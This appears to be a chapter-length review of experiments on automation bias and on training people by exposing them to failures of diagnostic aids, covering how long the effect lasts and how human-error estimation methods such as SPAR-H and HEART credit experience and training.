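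Medical schools have begun to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)* describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations and then worked with a chatbot on a diagnostic exercise. A pilot of this kind cannot show how the students would have used the chatbot without the lecture.

To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to give the course to a random half of their participants and show everyone the same flawed suggestions. They would also need to include cases with sound suggestions, to check whether the course makes people distrust good advice. About 95 physicians per group would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 60 to 40 percent on cases with flawed suggestions, even if each physician judged only one such case.

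## Practice with an aid that fails

In failure-exposure training, trainees experience their aid's failures instead of only being told that it can be wrong. The main experiments on this training come from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students worked with a diagnostic aid in AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. Every student was told that the aid could fail and that its output needed cross-checking, so the differences between groups show what exposure adds to instruction.

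*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a two-day course of this kind that 24 students took. On the first day, they practised finding and repairing faults by hand. This step has to come before any failure of the aid, because trainees who can't diagnose a fault alone have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the aid's.

On the second day the students first used the aid, which raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repair steps. They practised with it for three 20-minute units, with ten faults in all. For half of the students (the instructed group), the aid handled all ten correctly. For the others (the exposed group), it raised no alarm for two of the ten, but every diagnosis it gave was correct.

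Trainees can easily overlook the aid's failure to signal a fault, and those who do learn only that the aid works. The experimenters therefore asked the exposed students to write down every fault, and told them after each unit how well they had done. Bahner and colleagues mention the written record and the feedback only for the exposed group, so some of the benefit may have come from these rather than from the failures.

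The test followed on the same day, lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth, and handled the others correctly. A student made an omission error if she did not acknowledge a missed fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its range, and a commission error if she ordered the repair that matched the wrong diagnosis.

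### What practice with missed alarms changed

| | Instructed group | Exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The exposed students watched the system more closely than the instructed students, even while the aid was working well. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when nothing on the screen needed attention, they opened about a third more readings. The briefings in Skitka's experiment did not produce this habit to any measurable degree.

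The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 instructed students and 2 of 11 exposed students missing the first fault that the aid missed. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1 percent of the time. The experimenters had excluded one student for ignoring the procedure, and two more are missing from these counts. Even if those two were instructed students who caught the fault, 8 of 12 instructed students would have missed it.

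The gap between the instructed and exposed students had almost gone by the second missed alarm, because the instructed students' error rate dropped from 80 to 22 percent after the aid had failed once during the test. The exposed students did no better on the thirteenth fault than on the tenth, which makes it less likely that the thirteenth was easier to spot. Psychologists call this pattern, in which people do worse the first time an aid fails than at later failures, a first-failure effect.

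In effect, the training let students experience their first aid failure during practice. For every 100 students, it would have prevented about 62 omission errors at the first missed alarm and 4 at the second. Its value at work therefore depends on how soon staff would otherwise encounter a failure. If an aid misses something every week, new staff will soon learn the same lesson on the job after a few errors, but if it fails only once in a career, practice can help only if it comes before that failure.

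People also have to discover a live failure before they can learn from it. In AutoCAMS, an unnoticed fault pushes the readings further out of range until the trouble is obvious. But a tumour that a radiologist and her software both miss may not be found for years, and she may never hear about it. A hospital can't rely on live failures to train its staff unless it also tells them which cases they missed.

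### Why the lesson stayed with one kind of failure

On the fourteenth fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, a kind of failure the training had not covered. About 74 percent of the students (17 of 23) followed it, and the two groups erred almost equally often, though groups this small could hide a moderate difference. By then, however, the instructed students had also experienced two missed alarms, so every student had already seen the aid fail.

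The first nine faults allow a cleaner comparison, because the aid had not yet failed in the test. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses. Practice with missed alarms had made students watch the gauges between alarms, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly once an alarm sounded.

Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49 percent. About four-fifths of the commission errors came after an incomplete check. The rest came from students who had opened everything and still followed the diagnosis, as 11 did in the other AutoCAMS experiment.

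Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had earlier found the reverse pattern. During training, they gave the exposed group 2 wrong diagnoses in 10. Those students later verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it might fail. But they did not look at more readings when the aid reported no fault.

The earlier experiment is better evidence about checking than about errors. Five of the 24 students (21 percent) made a commission error. With 12 students in each group, chance could easily explain any split of those errors except all five in one group. The experiment's support for the idea that exposure reduces commission errors comes mainly from the findings that exposure increased verification and that students who verified less were more likely to err.

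Joachim Meyer's research on simple warning systems makes a similar distinction between compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, and reliance, which means taking no precautions when none does. A false alarm gives people a reason to comply less, and a failure to warn gives them a reason to rely less. Researchers still dispute whether the two are fully independent. Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function of a system spread to others, which did not happen in AutoCAMS.

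The AutoCAMS students were arguably being reasonable. In training, the exposed group had seen the aid diagnose eight faults, all correctly, so the only evidence they had against it concerned its alarms. If they had come to distrust everything it did, they would have spent time on checks they had no particular reason to make, and might have rejected good advice.

This result makes more work for course designers, though. A trainer who wants radiologists to resist both errors of their mammography software would have to show them tumours it left unmarked and harmless spots it marked. The experiments also compared only two functions, alarms and diagnoses, so they do not show whether practice with one kind of wrong diagnosis protects against another. This matters a great deal for an aid that can be wrong in many ways.

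### A single wrong diagnosis

Two failures in ten is a high rate. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues looked at the effect of a single failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported on the same 88 students in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

Students spent about four hours learning to identify and manage seven faults by hand, and on another day they had to pass a 45-minute test of those skills. They then did a short practice run with the aid, in which all its diagnoses were correct. The experimenters announced five half-hour blocks of work, more than anyone would actually do, so that nobody would anticipate the end and be on guard for a trick.

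The experimenters then randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. In two groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. The other two groups had the same sequences without the early failure.

In this course, students got their feedback from the simulation. If a student ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red and she had to keep controlling the system by hand until she found the right one. Unlike the earlier course, this one had no separate practice session in which the aid failed, and no instructor to point out the failure.

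| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Commission errors dropped from 20 to 5 percent when students had already experienced one failure of the aid. Manzey and colleagues report that a difference this large would occur by chance less than 3 percent of the time. Their chi-square test is an approximation that is less accurate when errors are few, and an exact test on the same counts gives about 5 percent. The benefit is probably real, but the result would look much weaker if one or two students had behaved differently.

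The early failure seems to have made a large difference after 5 correct diagnoses and hardly any after 20, but the counts can't settle whether the longer run weakened the protection. The gap narrowed mostly because students without an early failure made fewer errors after the longer run, 3 instead of 6, although a long run of correct diagnoses should have made them more careless. These changes are small enough to be chance, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the length of the run.

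Exposure may also have made students take in more of what they looked at. Of the 11 students who erred, 5 had opened every reading they needed. The experimenters stopped the simulation at once and asked what the readings had shown, and 4 of the 5 couldn't say correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. The pilots in Mosier's study had similarly remembered signs of an engine fire that were never there. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

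Students who experienced an early failure made only two errors in total, so at least three of these five came from the groups that didn't experience one. If exposure had affected only how many readings people opened, errors of this kind should have been about equally common with and without an early failure. Five errors are too few to show that they weren't, but they don't suggest that exposure leaves inattentive checking unchanged.

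### Trust recovered while checking stayed high

Manzey and colleagues expected the aid's correct diagnoses and its failures to have opposite effects. Each correct diagnosis should raise trust a little and make checking seem less worthwhile. If a person then skips a check and nothing bad happens, they should be more willing to skip the next one, which some researchers call learned carelessness. A failure should lower trust and encourage checking, and its effect should be much larger than that of a correct diagnosis.

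Trust in the aid changed roughly as expected. In the groups that worked for two hours, students rated their trust on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Among those who had not seen an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks. Among those who had, it fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses, then rose slowly over the next ten. It never reached the other group's level, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

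Students whose aid failed early opened 97.4 percent of the essential readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the other students, so they skipped about a third as many. They kept checking more through all four blocks, even as their trust recovered. Despite the extra checks, they did not take measurably longer to accept or reject a diagnosis.

A questionnaire could therefore mislead an employer about whether such training was still working. By the end of the session, the students reported trust as if they had forgotten the failure, but their mouse clicks showed that it still affected their checking. Questionnaire results from the group without an early failure would have been misleading in the opposite direction, because trust rose but checking did not fall significantly. Two hours may be too short for learned carelessness to develop, since people in real jobs form habits over months.

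### When people learn the aid's mistake

People don't always become careful after seeing an aid make errors. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample was a square of dark and light cells, and the students only had to judge which colour was more common. After 12 practice samples, half of the students classified 60 samples with labels from a simulated AI, and the other half did so alone.

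The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten in which 40 percent of the cells were dark. The researchers didn't warn the students that it could be wrong or tell them how they were doing. They also kept the wrong labels out of the first ten samples to avoid arousing distrust. Both groups then classified 25 new samples without the AI.

| | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
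|---|---|---|
| Errors on 40-percent-dark samples, with the AI on for the first group | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on 40-percent-dark samples, after the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| Evenly divided samples given the label the AI's error favoured | 76% | 39% |

The students had encountered the same failure ten times, yet about three-quarters of the extra errors remained after the AI was removed. The other group's error rate of 1 percent shows that the right answer was easy to see. These results suggest that repeated exposure to failures is not enough to teach caution.

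The last row suggests that the students had learned a rule. In the version of the task where dark cells indicated the disease, all 60 of the AI's labels fit the simple rule that a sample is positive when at least 40 percent of its cells are dark. A student who learned that rule would also call an evenly divided sample positive. Such samples had no right answer, so the 76 percent is not an error rate. Students can mistake a pattern of errors for a valid rule, whereas the isolated wrong diagnoses in AutoCAMS gave students no such pattern to copy.

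Feedback is the other obvious difference. The Berlin students learned that the aid had been wrong, either from the experimenter or from an alarm that stayed red. A medical student who saw mostly light cells under a label that called for mostly dark ones could not find out whether the label was wrong, and could reasonably wonder whether she had misunderstood the rule. Many apparently did not think the labels were wrong. The more mistakes students made on these samples, the more helpful they judged the AI, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

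The two sets of experiments also differed in the warnings, the hours of practice and the difficulty of the task, so they don't prove that feedback made the difference. Feedback is still the most plausible explanation. A radiologist who has used the same software for five years may have worked through hundreds of its mistakes, but if that explanation is right, she will have learned caution only from those she found out about. Some of the mistakes she missed may have shaped what she now thinks a harmless spot looks like.

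Students can pick up good habits from an aid in the same way. On the remaining samples, where the AI had been right, those who had used it made almost no errors after it was removed, compared with an error rate of 2 percent for the others. Vicente and colleagues describe the AI as a mentor, which fits both results. A trainer who wants people to learn from an aid's failures has to make sure they can tell when the aid is wrong.

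### From students to people at work

All of these experiments used students. Engineering students resemble trainee control-room operators, but they had used AutoCAMS for only days, whereas a pilot or radiologist has habits formed over years of using an aid. The briefings in the previous experiments seemed to help students more than professionals, and exposure to failures might do the same. Alternatively, exposure might help professionals more, because they have the skill to see that the aid is wrong once they have a reason to check.

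The error counts depend on very few events, because each AutoCAMS student faced at most two missed alarms and one wrong diagnosis in the part of the test that counted. Among students without relevant exposure, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis also varied within the same laboratory, from 20 percent in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues to 43 percent in their first and about 74 percent in the study of missed alarms. Exposure can prevent many more errors where most people err than where few do.

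Once the aid has failed, students in a laboratory may also guess that the experiment is about failures and that another is coming. Reichenbach and colleagues could conceal when the session would end, but not the early failure. At work, nobody plans the next failure, and it may not come for a year.

Practice may also help less if the real aid fails much less often than the training aid. In the study of missed alarms, the aid failed on 2 of 10 faults in training and 3 of 14 in the test, so the exposed students had learned roughly how reliable it was overall. But if a hospital trains its staff with an aid that fails on one case in five, and the real one fails on one in a thousand, the staff will notice the difference and, by Moray's reasoning, may be right to check less. It is encouraging that some students kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses, but the hospital's staff would see about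 a thousand between failures, on average.

The published measures do not show whether exposure to the aid's failures made students reject its correct diagnoses. They cover readings opened, time taken, trust, and errors made when the aid was wrong. In the 88-person experiment, the exposed students took no longer over correct diagnoses, which suggests that they did not hesitate over good advice. Where checking takes more than a few mouse clicks, a trainee who has just seen an aid fail might find it easier to ignore the aid than to check its advice.

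Pilots have begun to practise with failing automation in more realistic conditions. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes training 45 general aviation pilots to diagnose autopilot failures in a simulator that moves like an aircraft. Some had no foreknowledge of the failures and no guidance, some had a little guidance, and others had both foreknowledge and full guidance. The comparison is relevant to whether trainers should announce a failure or let people discover it. But the study, like Casner's, was designed to measure how well the pilots understood the automation, not how often it misled them.

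## Whether the effect of training lasts

The Berlin students faced a failing aid again within hours of first seeing one fail. A pilot or radiologist who takes a similar course may not face the failure it covered until months later. In experiments that exposed trainees to failures and then tested them with a failing aid, the longest delay seems to be one week. Nobody appears to have counted the errors of working pilots, clinicians or drivers a month or more after such training.

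### A test after one week

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) gave 45 people three and a half hours of training on a simulated process-control task, in which an automatic system handled faults. For some trainees the system detected and diagnosed every fault correctly. For others it detected faults but was prone to misdiagnosing them, and for the rest it was prone to missing them. A week later, all 45 came back for a three-hour test in which the system made both kinds of error.

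The people who had practised with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault. Bahner and colleagues had found on the day of training that practice with missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. Even a week later, these trainees don't seem to have drawn the general lesson that the system can be wrong.

Practice with a system that misses faults might even make people more willing to accept its diagnoses. They learn to watch the gauges when no alarm sounds. If the diagnosis is correct whenever an alarm does sound, they may conclude that the system gives alarms only when the diagnosis is certain. This is a guess, however, and people who practise with a perfect system have just as much reason to believe its diagnoses.

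Automation bias caused many more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. This is probably because a missed fault keeps pushing the readings out of range, which gives the operator more chances to notice it, while a wrong diagnosis gives her a reason to stop looking. A trainer who has time to cover only one kind of failure should probably have operators practice with wrong diagnoses. This may not apply to mammography software, because the radiologist gets no later warning when the software misses something.

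The three kinds of training also left people with different levels of trust in the system. These differences apparently lasted through the seven days without practice before the test, because they disappeared during the test itself, over a few hours of use. Everyone met the same failures in the test, and this shared experience seems to have replaced what each group had learnt in training.

The experiment was too small to detect a modest lasting benefit. If the groups were equal in size, each had 15 people. With groups that small and one response per person, scored as correct or an error, a study would have between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of missing even a fall in the error rate from 80 to 30 percent, depending on the statistical test.

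### How correct operation wears the lesson away

Lee and Moray (1992) found that a single failure can considerably lower people's trust in an automated process they supervise, and that trust then recovers gradually while the automation works correctly. Manzey and colleagues saw the same pattern in AutoCAMS, where it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

If trust in an aid recovers with the number of correct results a person sees, the effect of the same course could wear off at very different speeds in different jobs. A radiologist whose software marks 60 mammograms a day might see 20 correct results in a morning, while a control-room operator whose aid diagnoses two faults a month would need ten months. Nobody has tested whether trust recovers this way over such long periods, and time away from the aid may matter too.

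Trust can recover without a drop in checking, as it did in AutoCAMS. But the session lasted only two hours, so Manzey and colleagues couldn't show whether or when checking would have declined.

In a related experiment, however, training experience had no strong effect on performance or complacency. The forty participants trained for three hours on a complex process-control simulation with a system that was either always reliable or reliable half the time. In a test of two and a half hours, the system was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. Reliability during the test mattered more. Participants became complacent when it was high, and performed worse and felt less confident when it was low.

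The weak effect is discouraging because a system that is only 50 percent reliable exposes trainees to far more failures than most courses would include. But only people who had the 60 percent reliable system in the test could be misled by it. If the researchers divided participants equally, that leaves ten with each kind of training. With groups that small, at least five more people would have to err in one group than in the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level in an exact test. Measures such as how often people check can reveal smaller differences.

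Participants could also choose among six levels of automation, and their preferences varied widely. Most chose a level that did most of the work but left the decisions to them. Automated aids used at work rarely offer so much choice. Some participants may have protected themselves from automation bias through the level they chose, regardless of their training.

Showing trainees another failure might restore what the first one taught them. Some AutoCAMS students did not see the aid give a wrong diagnosis until after two hours. Their trust then dropped slightly below its starting level. Students who had already seen a failure lost trust again after the second, but less than after the first.

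*How Can I Trust You?* compares drives in which the automation failed early with drives in which it failed late. Trust fell by an average of 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one. The difference could easily be due to chance. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop about 11 percentage points smaller after a late failure to one 19 points larger, so timing could still matter a good deal.

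Similar percentage drops in trust can leave some people warier than others because they start from different levels. Suppose a new user rates her trust at 6 out of 10 and a long-standing user rates his at 8. After drops of 31 and 35 percent, her rating is about 4.1 and his is 5.2, not far below where she began. A single staged failure may therefore leave experienced staff more trusting than beginners, even if it shocks them just as much.

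### Whether the first failure is special

Failure-exposure training lets people experience an aid's first failure in a simulator. It helps only if people handle the first failure worse than later ones (a first-failure effect).

The 88-person AutoCAMS experiment is the clearest evidence for the effect because everyone faced the same wrong diagnosis at the end. Students who had already seen the aid fail followed it less than a quarter as often as the others. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, omission errors fell between the first missed alarm and the second, but this is weaker evidence because the two alarms concerned different faults.

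Skitka's first flying experiment is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of this kind. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's 6 false directives. Even if every student had followed the first one, they must have followed the other five 58 percent of the time:

(3.92 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.58

If their error rate had dropped from 80 percent at the first failure to 22 percent afterwards, as the rate did in the study of missed alarms, they would have followed only about 1.9 of the 6. Singh and colleagues' participants likewise missed 59 percent of the failures of a computer whose reliability stayed constant, although it failed repeatedly during the hour.

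Whether people discover the failure could explain the difference. The AutoCAMS students soon found out when they had followed bad advice, but a student in Skitka's simulator may have obeyed false directives without ever realising they were false, so she could have reached the third having learned nothing from the first two.

Some experiments can't help settle whether the effect of training lasts because they look only at the first failure. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared wrong advice with missing advice at the first failure after a run of correct operation. That design tests people when they are probably least prepared, but it doesn't show how they would do at the next failure.

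How long training has to last therefore depends on whether people find out when the automation fails at work. If an operator discovers every failure, her training only has to protect her until the first one, which will teach her the lesson again. When failures go undiscovered, as a missed tumour may, the training has to last until the next course, and a rapid decline in its effect would do the most harm.

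### Remembering how to check and still doing it

People can retain a complex skill for months without practice. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 people on a forerunner of AutoCAMS. Some learned exact procedures for dealing with faults, while others learned how the parts of the system affect one another. Seventeen returned eight months later, with no practice in between. The researchers expected a general decline in performance and didn't find one.

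The 17 who returned may have been keener or more confident than the eight who didn't, which would make retention look better than it was. Participants also supervised automatic controllers and stepped in when something broke, so they had no aid that offered wrong diagnoses. The result suggests that people trained to find faults will still know how to check a diagnosis eight months later, but it doesn't show that they will choose to check.

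The one change relevant to checking was that participants in the second test concentrated more on the main control task when faults were complex. Sauer and colleagues had predicted such adjustments from a theory that people under strain protect their most important task and let less important ones slip. An operator who regards cross-checking as an extra duty could therefore drop it early, even though her control of the system looks as good as ever.

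Other research they review suggests that the type of skill also matters. People forget little of a continuous skill such as steering, but are more likely to forget procedures made up of separate steps. Checking a diagnosis in AutoCAMS is such a procedure, so people may be more likely to forget it.

Using an aid can also affect skills unevenly. In the first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students worked by hand, then with an aid, then by hand again. Unlike the other students, those whose aid had carried out the repairs didn't improve at stabilising the system by hand. But they improved as much at diagnosing faults as students who had never had an aid.

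The students with this most automated aid nevertheless checked the hardest faults less completely. They mostly skipped the control actions that a full check required, such as changing a setting and watching the result. The aid normally performed control actions for them, and they seem to have left these actions to it out of habit even when checking. They still had the knowledge they needed to catch a wrong diagnosis but had stopped using part of it.

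An annual exam in manual control or fault diagnosis would not have revealed this problem. To find out whether staff still check an aid's output, an employer has to give them wrong output with no sign of a fault and see what they do.

### How often to repeat the training

The best interval between courses depends on how fast the protection fades, which nobody has measured. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the protection halves every H months, that each course restores it fully, and that staff repeat the course every R months. If the aid is equally likely to fail at any time between courses, the average share of the protection that remains when it fails is

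(1 − 2^(−R/H)) ÷ (0.693 × R/H)

| Time for protection to halve | Course every 12 months | Course every 6 months | Course every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 24% | 42% |
| 6 months | 54% | 72% | 85% |
| 24 months | 85% | 92% | 96% |

The AutoCAMS students who had seen one failure made about 16 percentage points fewer commission errors. A yearly course with the same immediate effect on hospital staff would prevent an average of about 13 errors per 100 wrong diagnoses if the protection halved every two years, and about 2 if it halved every month. More frequent courses would add little if the protection halved every two years. If it halved every month, more than half of the benefit would be lost even with a course every three months, and the hospital might do better to include occasional test cases in the daily work.

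The model is probably wrong in detail. Protection may last for a while and then drop quickly, or each repetition may make it more durable. Live failures that staff discover would also restore some of it. Testing any of these possibilities would require the error rates of trained people at several delays after training, and those measurements are missing.

Mbelekani and Bengler, in *Systemizing Long-Term Research*, say the long-term effects of automation on users have been neglected, largely because studying them is difficult and expensive. They add that researchers struggle to define how long a study must run to capture a change in behaviour. For training, it is sensible to follow the employer's schedule and test people just before their next course is due.

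Airlines could test whether the effect lasts at a modest cost, since they already bring pilots back to the simulator at regular intervals. An airline could randomly choose which pilots get a false warning at one session, then give everyone a different false warning at the next. The difference between the two groups' error rates would show how much of the protection remained. The airline could also vary the time between sessions to see how fast the protection fades.

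## How much reduction to write into an error estimate

Nobody has measured how fast the effect of failure-exposure training fades, but a safety analyst still has to estimate the probability of error. She usually starts with a basic error probability for the type of task, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, poor procedures or inexperience. A factor above 1 is a penalty, and one below 1 is a credit. A credit of 0.5 for experience assumes that experienced people make half as many errors as ordinary staff.

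### The multipliers in use

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from Swain and Guttmann's handbook, is the oldest of the methods still in common use. Analysts using it adjust for experience and stress together, and count people as novices during their first six months at a task. For a step-by-step task under extreme stress, they multiply the basic error probability by 5 for a skilled person and by 10 for a novice. Without unusual stress, they use the same value for both on such tasks.

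SPAR-H, a simpler method used by analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts from an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. Jeremy Williams proposed HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in 1985 for industry in general. It has nine types of task and 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier.

| Method | Inexperienced | Ordinary | Highly experienced |
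|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | up to 2 times the skilled value | 1 | no separate level |
| HEART | up to 3 | 1 | no credit |
| SPAR-H, diagnosis | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SPAR-H, action | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

HEART also has a separate multiplier of up to 17 for an unfamiliar situation. The analyst judges how much of each condition applies and scales the multiplier accordingly:

effect = (maximum multiplier − 1) × share that applies + 1

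If the analyst thinks half of the inexperience condition applies to a newly qualified technician, the technician's multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.

The evidence behind SPAR-H's values is thin. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of them to THERP, and it isn't clear what data THERP's multipliers came from. The penalty of 10 began as THERP's value for a novice under considerable stress. THERP's value for a skilled person under the same stress is 5, so inexperience accounts for only a factor of 2. SPAR-H has a separate multiplier for stress, so an analyst who applies both may count some of the stress twice.

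The credit of 0.5 has also changed its meaning. SPAR-H's 1995 version had four combinations of experience and training:

| | Poor training | Good training |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience | 10 | 1 |
| High experience | 5 | 0.5 |

Good training cut the estimate tenfold and experience halved it. The halving came from THERP's comparison of skilled people with novices. Later versions merged experience and training into one factor with three levels, and well-trained people with little experience became the "nominal" level. An expert now gets the same credit relative to ordinary staff that THERP supported only relative to novices. (Boring and Blackman's table for the 2005 version also prints the resulting diagnosis probability as 0.05. Half of 0.01 is 0.005.)

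None of these values seems to come from work with decision aids. Swain and Guttmann finished their handbook in 1983 and Williams proposed HEART in 1985, both before research on automation bias began. One HEART task type involves an automated system that interprets the situation for the operator, but its error probability of 0.00002 is for accurate interpretations and can't be used when the aid is wrong.

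A later review, Bell and Williams (2016), *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, did not fill the gap. They screened about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error counts, at least ten participants per condition, and participants who resembled the working population. They left 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, either because new evidence supported them or because they found no evidence against them, so an unchanged multiplier may have no new evidence behind it. They also added two conditions, distraction and time of day.

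Bell and Williams raised the age penalty to a factor of 1.16 for every ten years on tasks of recall, recognition and detection. For someone 25 years older than a colleague, that compounds to about 1.45, enough to cancel a typical reduction for experience. An analyst shouldn't combine this penalty with a reduction taken from a study of older experts, though, because those experts' error rate already includes any effect of age.

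SPAR-H has a level that roughly fits a wrong aid, an interface with missing or misleading information. Its multiplier of 50 raises the probability of a wrong diagnosis from 1 percent to 50 percent. That is within the range found in experiments with wrong aids, but only by coincidence. Boring and Blackman trace the multiplier to THERP's value for controls that work the opposite way from what most people expect. High experience would then halve the estimate to 25 percent, but the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues erred on 54.5 percent of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

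### What IDHEAS changes

The NRC's newer method, described in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), has 20 factors and no single multiplier for experience and training. The NRC lists training among the personnel factors and familiarity with the scenario among the task factors, so an analyst can treat a veteran as well trained but unfamiliar with the way an aid has just failed. A wrong diagnosis from an aid fits naturally under another task factor, the availability and reliability of information.

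IDHEAS-ECA also combines conditions differently. A few factors, including familiarity and information, set the base probability. The others modify it, and the analyst adds their effects instead of multiplying them. If two conditions would separately double and triple the error rate, multiplying gives a factor of 6, while adding gives a factor of 4 (the base rate of 1 plus increases of 1 and 2). The choice is unsettled enough that the NRC commissioned a review of its technical basis, which included interviews with people who had developed such methods.

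The evidence behind IDHEAS comes from other fields as well as nuclear plants, and the NRC has published it in 27 tables, including one on the combined effects of several factors. Experiments in which people used aids that were wrong could therefore inform the method too. That doesn't settle how much to lower the error estimate for an experienced or recently trained person when an aid fails.

### The measured effects

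The next table gives the main results as ratios, dividing the error rate of the more experienced or better-trained group by that of the other group. An analyst can read each ratio as a credit for experience or training. The last column gives the same ratio for people working without the aid, where the study allows it. In the aneurysm row, an error is any rating of a harmless spot other than "certainly not present", which is a looser standard than recommending a needless follow-up.

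| Study and groups | Error rate, less experienced or trained | Error rate, more experienced or trained | Ratio | Odds ratio | Ratio without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced and very experienced radiologists | 80.2% | 54.5% | 0.68 | 0.30 | – |
| Kim and colleagues: residents and neuroradiologists | 77% | 37% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media*: students and physicians with 11 or more years | 83% | 64% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
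| Rainey and colleagues: student and qualified radiographers | 51% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Kücking and colleagues: clinicians without and with a wound-care certificate | 46% | 29% | 0.63 | 0.48 | – |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*: public and cadets | 18.2% | 8.3% | 0.46 | 0.41 | – |
| Skitka: normal and automation-bias briefing | 64% | 43% | 0.67 | 0.43 | – |
| Bahner and colleagues: without and with practice on missed alarms | 80% | 18% | 0.23 | 0.06 | – |
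| Manzey and colleagues: without and with one earlier wrong diagnosis | 20% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | – |

Turned around, the first row means that inexperienced radiologists erred 1.5 times as often as very experienced ones, with an odds ratio of 3.4.

The last column matters because the basic probability may already reflect the operator's ordinary skill. If it does, the analyst should credit expertise only for what it adds when the aid is wrong. A rough measure of this is the aided ratio divided by the unaided one, which is 0.48 for the aneurysm study, 0.92 for the radiography study and 1.14 for the eardrum study. In the eardrum study, the experienced physicians' relative advantage was smaller with the wrong aid than without it.

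The training ratios look more impressive, but they rest on few errors. The last row of the table, for example, compares 9 errors among 44 students with 2 among another 44. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio comes from its logarithm:

standard error = √(1/2 − 1/44 + 1/9 − 1/44) = 0.75

interval = 0.22 × e^(±1.96 × 0.75) = 0.05 to 0.97

So the true effect could be anything from a twentyfold reduction to almost none. For missed alarms, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.06 to 0.83. The calculation assumes that every decision was independent, which is reasonable when each student makes one decision. It would be misleading for the aneurysm study, where three readers made all 30 decisions in each group.

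### When the error rate is high

Multiplying an error rate by a penalty works well when errors are rare, but at high rates it can give results above 100 percent. If very experienced radiologists err 54.5 percent of the time, SPAR-H's penalty of 3 for inexperience on an action would put the rate for beginners at 164 percent.

The 2005 manual for SPAR-H has a correction for this, which analysts apply when three or more conditions make performance worse:

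corrected probability = (basic × multiplier) ÷ (basic × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

Suppose an operator has barely enough time for a diagnosis (a multiplier of 10), is under extreme stress (5) and faces a highly complex problem (5). The combined multiplier is 250. Plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 250, or 2.5, which can't be a probability. The correction gives

2.5 ÷ (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 2.5 ÷ 3.49 = 0.72

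If the operator is also highly experienced, the combined multiplier drops to 125 and the corrected probability drops to 0.56. The 0.5 multiplier for high experience reduces the estimate by only 22 percent.

The formula multiplies the basic odds of an error (its probability divided by the probability of no error) to get the corrected odds, so any multiplier the analyst enters acts as an odds ratio. With the radiologists' odds ratio of 3.4, the formula correctly turns the experts' 54.5 percent into the beginners' 80 percent. With the plain ratio of the two percentages, 1.5, it gives only 64 percent.

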